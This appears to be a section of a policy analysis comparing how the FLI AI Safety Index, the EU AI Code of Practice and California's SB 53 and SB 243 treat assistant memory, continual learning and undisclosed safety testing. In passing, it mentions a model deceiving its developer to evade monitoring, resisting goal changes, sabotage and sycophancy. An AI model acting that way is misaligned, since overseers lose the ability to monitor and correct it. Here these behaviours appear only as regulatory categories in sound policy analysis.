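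The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in areas such as risk assessment and governance, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. No company scored above C+ overall, though a different panel might have graded differently.

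None of the 37 indicators mentions memory or training incentives that extend across sessions. Two of the seven graders, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, wrote the 2020 paper on hidden incentives, but the institute chose the indicators. The institute acknowledges that its measures of current harm, mostly safety benchmarks and documented incidents, probably miss a good deal of harm, including delusions associated with AI and the loss of independent thinking. Both are among the harms one would most expect from an assistant that knows its user well.

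Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that developers report safety measurements taken over long periods of realistic use. A developer that did so would earn no specific credit in these surveys. Adding a field for these measurements would take little work and would at least record when a developer hasn't reported any.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies can ignore a survey, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet this requirement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it sends the EU's AI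 Office a Model Report explaining why it considers these risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code comes closest, of the rules considered here, to addressing the concerns about persistence. The capabilities it lists for companies to consider include long-horizon planning and learning new tasks, and the tendencies include harmful resistance to goal changes. Neither list names memory. The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators access and to monitor models after release to check whether the case for accepting the risks still holds.

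Under the Code, a company that adds memory to an existing model must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that the change has materially undermined the report's argument. The Code's examples of such changes include a material change in capabilities through further training or access to additional tools, and a material change in how the model is built into products. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release.

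If a company's report argues that its model can't carry out a harmful plan because it forgets everything when a session ends, adding memory would undermine that argument. If the argument is that the model is bad at chemistry, memory may make no difference. In both cases, the company is the first to judge whether its argument still holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, so the office should learn before long of a memory feature that changes what the model can do.

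The definition of harmful manipulation covers only strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. It does not cover an assistant that praises one man's plan for a café. If an assistant contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health, the company would have to report it as a serious incident, but only after the harm had happened, generally within 15 days of learning of the assistant's involvement.

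### California's two laws

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing power. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. It says the possible causes include a model that evades its developer's control. Most harms from an assistant with memory fall outside this definition. For example, a million people could each become somewhat dependent on a chatbot without any single incident causing it.

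A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, but it requires a large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough. Adding memory doesn't change the weights, so a developer has a good argument that it has modified the product and not the model. A regulator could answer that a model that can resume last month's work is substantially different in practice. The text is unclear, though the developer's reading seems more natural.

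In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. It covers sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In the framework, Anthropic says it publishes a system card or an addendum with each new model family. When Anthropic connected Claude's memory to an agent in August 2026, the change did not involve a new model family.

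Continual learning fits the phrase better, because it does change the model. But if a developer updates the weights every few hours, each update may be too small to count as substantial, even if a year of them together would. SB 53 has no rule for adding small changes together. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General revise key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

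Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. One kind of critical safety incident is relevant to oversight of persistent agents. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

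The second law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition is the only place in these three texts where persistence matters much. Adding memory could therefore bring a chatbot under the law. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt, so it is arguable whether the law covers a general assistant that someone uses both to draft emails and to talk about a divorce.

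Once the law covers a chatbot, the operator's duties do not depend on the chatbot's memory. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and publish the details. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The law would not require this reminder for a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night for a year. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their suicide protocols and on how often they referred users to crisis services.

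An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. That is close to a rule against the tutor who leaves each lesson unfinished. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Not on the lists of risk sources | Not named | Implied in the definition of a companion |
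| Long-term planning | A capability to consider | Not named | Not named |
| Learning after release | Further training can require an update | Covered if the model is "substantially modified" | Not named |
| Monitoring after release | Required for severe risks | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Yearly reports on crisis referrals |
| Does adding memory require a new report? | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks | Unclear, probably not | No, but it may bring the chatbot under the law |

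### How to interpret silence

No rule clearly requires developers to publish an assessment of persona drift or of incentives across sessions, so their silence could mean that they never made one. In an earlier case, OpenAI published no result on sycophancy with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and it turned out that the company had not tested for it.

There is also evidence that companies assess far more than they publish. In 2024, when companies first submitted reports on themselves for the transparency index, they each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of these disclosures were very simple, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labour to create training data.

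When a survey finds no disclosure, the researchers may simply have missed it. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for six companies. It found relevant information that the human researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. The agent also missed information, and an expert had to check its results.

How much a silence matters depends on how likely the company would have been to speak. Let *a* be the probability, before reading anything, that a company assessed a risk, and *d* the probability that it would mention the assessment in a given document. Assume that a company never describes an assessment it didn't make. If the document is silent, the probability that the company assessed the risk anyway is

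a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

Suppose *a* is 0.5. If companies rarely describe such work in launch posts, so that *d* is 0.1, silence in a post lowers the probability that the work was done only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they usually describe it in system cards, so that *d* is 0.8, silence in a card lowers the probability to 17 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why thirteen launch posts that don't mention persona drift are weaker evidence that no such work was done than one thorough system card that doesn't mention it.

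Security and competition, the usual reasons for saying less, justify some omissions better than others. Security is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that plants false memories, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that a test took place. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they leave other indicators unanswered, yet disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn the point for that indicator. Competition is a better excuse for secrecy about rewards, because training design is among a company's most valuable secrets. Even so, a company that doesn't use return visits to train or select its models could say so without revealing what it uses instead.

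Companies may also feel that speculative risks do not belong in a product notice. That is reasonable for a launch post, but less persuasive for system cards and risk reports, where developers already discuss the risk of sabotage by models with no history of it.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice using public information. Internal records would be the best way to distinguish the two. A launch review for a memory feature, dated before release, would show which risks staff considered, which tests they ran and what they decided not to address. Such records seldom become public unless an employee leaks them or a court orders the company to produce them. SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue, so some records may become public through lawsuits.

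Regulators' files would help with catastrophic risks, though the public doesn't see the Model Reports sent to the AI Office, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But if a Model Report omits emotional dependence, the company may simply not have considered it one of the risks it had to cover. SB 53 lets developers remove material from the documents they must publish if this protects trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This usually lets readers tell whether a subject was removed or never included.

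Outside reviewers with access, such as METR in its review of Anthropic's risk report, could compare a company's public account with its private one. The company would have to show them how it trains and selects its models, and let them report when a test doesn't exist.

Asking companies directly might settle part of the matter sooner. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a 35-question survey, and learned from it that outside testing of an OpenAI model ended only after a period of broad internal use. The institute could ask whether a company tested its latest model with months of accumulated memory, and whether users' return visits influence which version the company releases. Neither answer would help an attacker. Five of the nine companies surveyed replied in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.
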